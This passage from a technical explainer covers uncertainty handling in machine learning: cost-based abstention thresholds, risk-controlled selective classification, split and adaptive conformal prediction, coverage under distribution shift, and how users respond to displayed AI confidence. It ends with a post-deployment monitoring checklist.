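In the earlier example of 100 predictions, 45 of 50 were right at a confidence of 0.95, 21 of 30 at 0.80 and 12 of 20 at 0.60. If an error has a loss of 4 and a referral has a loss of 1, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.75. The system then answers 80 cases with 14 errors and refers 20, for a total loss of 76. Answering only the 50 cases at 0.95 gives a total loss of 70. With so few examples, this difference could easily be due to chance, so this method needs several hundred examples.

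Sometimes the requirement is a maximum error rate instead of a cost. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds a threshold for a chosen maximum:

1. Sort the held-out examples by confidence and pick a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the m answers above it and the k errors among them.
3. Find the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. This is the rate b at which the chance of k or fewer errors in m answers equals a small number δ.
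4. If b is below the maximum, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Repeat until the search ends.

The upper limit b can be much higher than the observed error rate. In the example, 5 of the 50 most confident answers are wrong, but with δ = 0.05 the limit is about 20%. Even 300 answers without an error only show that the error rate is below about 1%. Because the search tries several thresholds, the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps.

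Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of 6.5%, using about 5,000 held-out images and δ = 0.001.

| Maximum error rate | Images answered | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

*Learn then Test* (2021) extends this kind of guarantee to other measures of error. A weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate only on average over possible held-out sets, lets the system answer more often. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compared the two approaches on ImageNet with 1,000 held-out images. *Learn then Test* was the most cautious method. The method with the average guarantee needed a correction of only 0.006, which was small enough to leave out in that case.

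### How well networks abstain

Networks differ greatly in their risk-coverage curves. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on its most confident 47% of images and 95% on its most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, reached neither accuracy at any coverage.

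Networks trained by distillation, which teaches one network to imitate another, were usually better at ranking their answers. Abstention was consistently worse with MC dropout, using 30 passes, than with softmax confidence. Size and accuracy had almost no correlation with ECE across all the networks, but the correlation was often strong within a family.

Galil and colleagues also give an example in which proper scores favour the less useful system. Model A predicts share prices with 95% accuracy, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. Model A has the better Brier score (0.05 versus 0.16), but an investor who acts only on Model B's more confident predictions never loses money.

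*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a system falls short of perfect ranking. If a network has accuracy a and every right answer ranks above every wrong one, its accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. In the example with 78 right answers, perfect ranking would give 97.5% accuracy at 80% coverage, while the network's actual accuracy is 82.5%. The paper attributes such gaps to noisy labels, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, too little data and distribution shift. Each cause has its own remedy, such as repeated labelling for noise or a larger network for a weak model.

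They conclude that rescaling confidence does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the ranking. Galil and colleagues, however, report that temperature scaling greatly improved the ranking, which is possible with more than two classes. But the networks that benefited tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse at ranking. Overconfident networks have a fitted temperature above 1, so temperature scaling is a poor way to improve their abstention.

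Language models can abstain by saying they can't answer, but often don't when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but the models still failed to abstain. Both results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so current models should be tested separately.

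### Split conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a system can return a set of answers. Split conformal prediction builds sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, using any trained model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps for a classifier:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%, and set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
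2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the true class. A high score means the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.06 for fox and 0.04 for wolf, the set is {cat, dog}. If the network instead gives cat a probability of 0.97, the set contains only cat.

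The set is guaranteed to contain the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which here means between 90% and 91%. This is because the new input's true class also has a score. If the new input comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to be in any position when all 100 are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

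This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that changing their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. Even if the model's probabilities are random noise, the sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but only because they are too large to be useful.

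The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With any one set of 99 examples, the long-run rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 86%. With 1,000 examples it is usually between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover each input or group

Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though someone in group B who relied on it would be badly misled.

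Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual input, because held-out data almost never contain the same input twice. The same problem makes the true ECE hard to estimate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the proofs.

The guarantee can hold for each of a few known groups if the system computes a separate cut-off from each group's held-out examples. The system can do the same for each class, so that sets contain "cancer" in 90% of the cases where the patient has cancer. Each group or class then needs several hundred held-out examples of its own.

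Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose half of all sets have only one class and contain the true class 82% of the time, while the other half are larger and contain it 98% of the time. Average coverage is 90%, but a user who assumes that figure applies to single-class sets would overestimate their reliability. Coverage is therefore worth measuring separately for small and large sets, as well as for important groups.

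### Adaptive sets and intervals

The basic method gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by using a different score, which is the sum of the class probabilities from the most probable class down to and including the true class. If the cut-off from the held-out data is 0.95, the set for a new input includes classes from most to least probable until their total reaches 0.95. For the photograph above, the totals are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.96, so the set becomes {cat, dog, fox}.

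For numerical predictions, conformalised quantile regression starts with a network trained to predict a low and a high value, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The loss for percentile γ is γ times the size of the error when the true value is above the prediction, and 1 − γ times the size of the error when it is below. For the 95th percentile (γ = 0.95), predicting too low therefore gives 19 times the loss of predicting too high by the same amount.

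The score is how far the true value falls outside the predicted interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. If the network predicts 10 to 14 metres and the cut-off is 0.8, the corrected interval is 9.2 to 14.8 metres. A negative cut-off would narrow the interval.

If a network already predicts a standard deviation σ, the score can be |y − prediction|/σ. If the cut-off is 2, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 2σ. The spread of an ensemble or of MC dropout predictions can also serve as σ, which gives those methods the coverage guarantee they otherwise lack. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible, because a standard deviation may not be a good guide to the percentiles.

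### Coverage when the data change

All these guarantees depend on the held-out scores being representative of those in use, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) emphasises. If the difference between the two is known, weighting the held-out scores can restore the guarantee. Suppose half the held-out brain scans come from infants and half from adults, but only 5% of future patients will be infants. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and the cut-off comes from the weighted scores. This works only if the relationship between scans and diseases stays the same within each group.

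For gradual drift, a common approach is to use only recent scores or give older ones less weight. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2 Σ w_i ε_i,

where w_i is the weight of example i, after normalisation, and ε_i measures how much the distribution has changed since then, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. If every ε_i is 0.02, coverage is at least about 86% for a target of 90%. Nobody can measure ε_i exactly in practice. Discounting old examples also leaves fewer to work with. If each example counts 1% less than the next, even an endless history is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted examples.

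Angelopoulos and Bates tried a moving window on temperature forecasts that included a sudden change in the data. With the window, coverage quickly returned to the 90% target after the change. Without the window, coverage was too low even before the change.

Online methods adjust the error rate itself. Adaptive conformal inference starts with α_1 = α and updates it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

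where miss_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Adding up the updates shows that after T predictions the average miss rate is within about 1/(γT) of α, however the data change. After 10,000 predictions that is one percentage point. But the system must learn every outcome soon after its prediction, and a good long-run average can hide a period when most sets were wrong.

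### Prediction sets for language models

On multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction works for a language model as it does for any classifier. For free text, the classes can be the groups of sampled answers that semantic entropy uses. An answer's score can be 1 minus the share of samples that match it. With a cut-off of 0.75, a question whose samples are 60% Vienna, 30% Prague and 10% Salzburg gets the set {Vienna, Prague}.

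A set built from sampled answers can't contain the right answer if the model never produces it. If 15% of questions have no correct sample, coverage can't exceed 85%. The system must then either accept a higher error rate or add "none of these" to the set. For longer responses, some methods remove doubtful claims or make them vaguer until the response meets the chosen error rate, which can leave little useful content.

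User questions also change constantly, so exchangeability is hard to defend. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) warns that conformal guarantees usually don't hold under such shifts. It reviews 40 uncertainty methods for language models, 19 of which learn from labelled data, and only 10 of those 19 had been tested under distribution shift. A conformal set for a chatbot is therefore best treated as a well-tuned heuristic unless the chatbot's questions come from a narrow and stable source.

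### How people respond to displayed confidence

Referral and prediction sets both leave the final decision to a person, who may not use the confidence as intended. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers, both right and wrong, came with high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase.

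On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same, at 3.77 and 3.62. Displayed confidence and correctness had similarly small effects on the ratings. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. This may be partly because trust was higher to begin with. They suggest that cautious confidence displays may be preferable, but understating confidence would also make people check more correct answers.

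In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence of 85% as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as its agreement with a source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, which would make checking seem unnecessary to users. In a survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, but asking it for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer.

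A model's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that declining to answer some questions did not make people think a system was more confident in its definite answers.

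None of this shows that people make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and others in which showing confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study, hedged wording made users accept fewer answers but did not improve accuracy. A referral is therefore only worthwhile if the reviewer has skills or information that the model lacks.

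Devic and colleagues argue that research on language models has largely neglected this question. Few of the 40 methods had been tested with users. Only 2 of the 22 benchmarks used to evaluate them had realistic questions that people find difficult, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice, possibly because people give advice too little weight and exaggerated confidence compensates for that.

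That is a reason to test the display on users, but not to distort the probabilities that the system uses for its own thresholds. Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who work alone, people who see only the model's advice, and people who see both the advice and its uncertainty. Without the second group, researchers can't tell whether any benefit came from showing the uncertainty or from the advice alone.

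### Monitoring after deployment

As a warning, Devic and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic performed poorly in use, partly because of distribution shift. Clinicians came to trust the tool so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

To notice such a failure early, a team should log the following for every case, within the limits of privacy rules:

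- the input or its main features, the time and the source, such as the hospital or scanner
- the versions of the model, the correction and the threshold
- the answer, with its confidence before and after correction, or the full prediction set
- whether the system answered or referred the case, what the person decided and what turned out to be true.

The team can check average confidence, the share of cases referred to a person, and the average set size daily, because none of them require labels. A sudden change in any of them usually means that the inputs have changed. But all three can stay the same while accuracy falls, so the team also needs to label a random sample of recent cases. The sample must include cases that the system answered itself, because otherwise only the doubtful cases will have labels. Labelers should not see the system's answer before giving their own.

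If accuracy above the threshold should be 95%, the standard error with 400 labelled answers is 1.1 percentage points. A result of 94% could therefore be due to chance, but 92% is a clear warning. A team that tests every week at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, and can check an alarm with a second sample before acting.

The correction and the conformal cut-off need refitting after any change to the model, the prompt or the equipment that supplies the inputs. They also need refitting when labelled samples show a persistent gap between confidence and accuracy, as long as confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones. The team should refit them on recent data and test them on cases that arrive later. If only the costs have changed, a new threshold is enough. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that a stored curve of accuracy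 against the share of cases rejected makes this quick.

Some problems call for withdrawing the confidence estimate and referring every case, or returning to an earlier version that still passes its tests:

- Confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC close to 0.5 on recent cases.
- Answers above the threshold cost more than referrals would, and refitting doesn't solve the problem.
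- A refitted correction fails again on the next batch, which suggests that the data are changing faster than labels arrive.
- Errors or missed answers are concentrated in one group. If the system can identify that group, it may be enough to withdraw the estimate there.
- Outcomes have stopped arriving, so nobody can tell whether any of the other problems has occurred.
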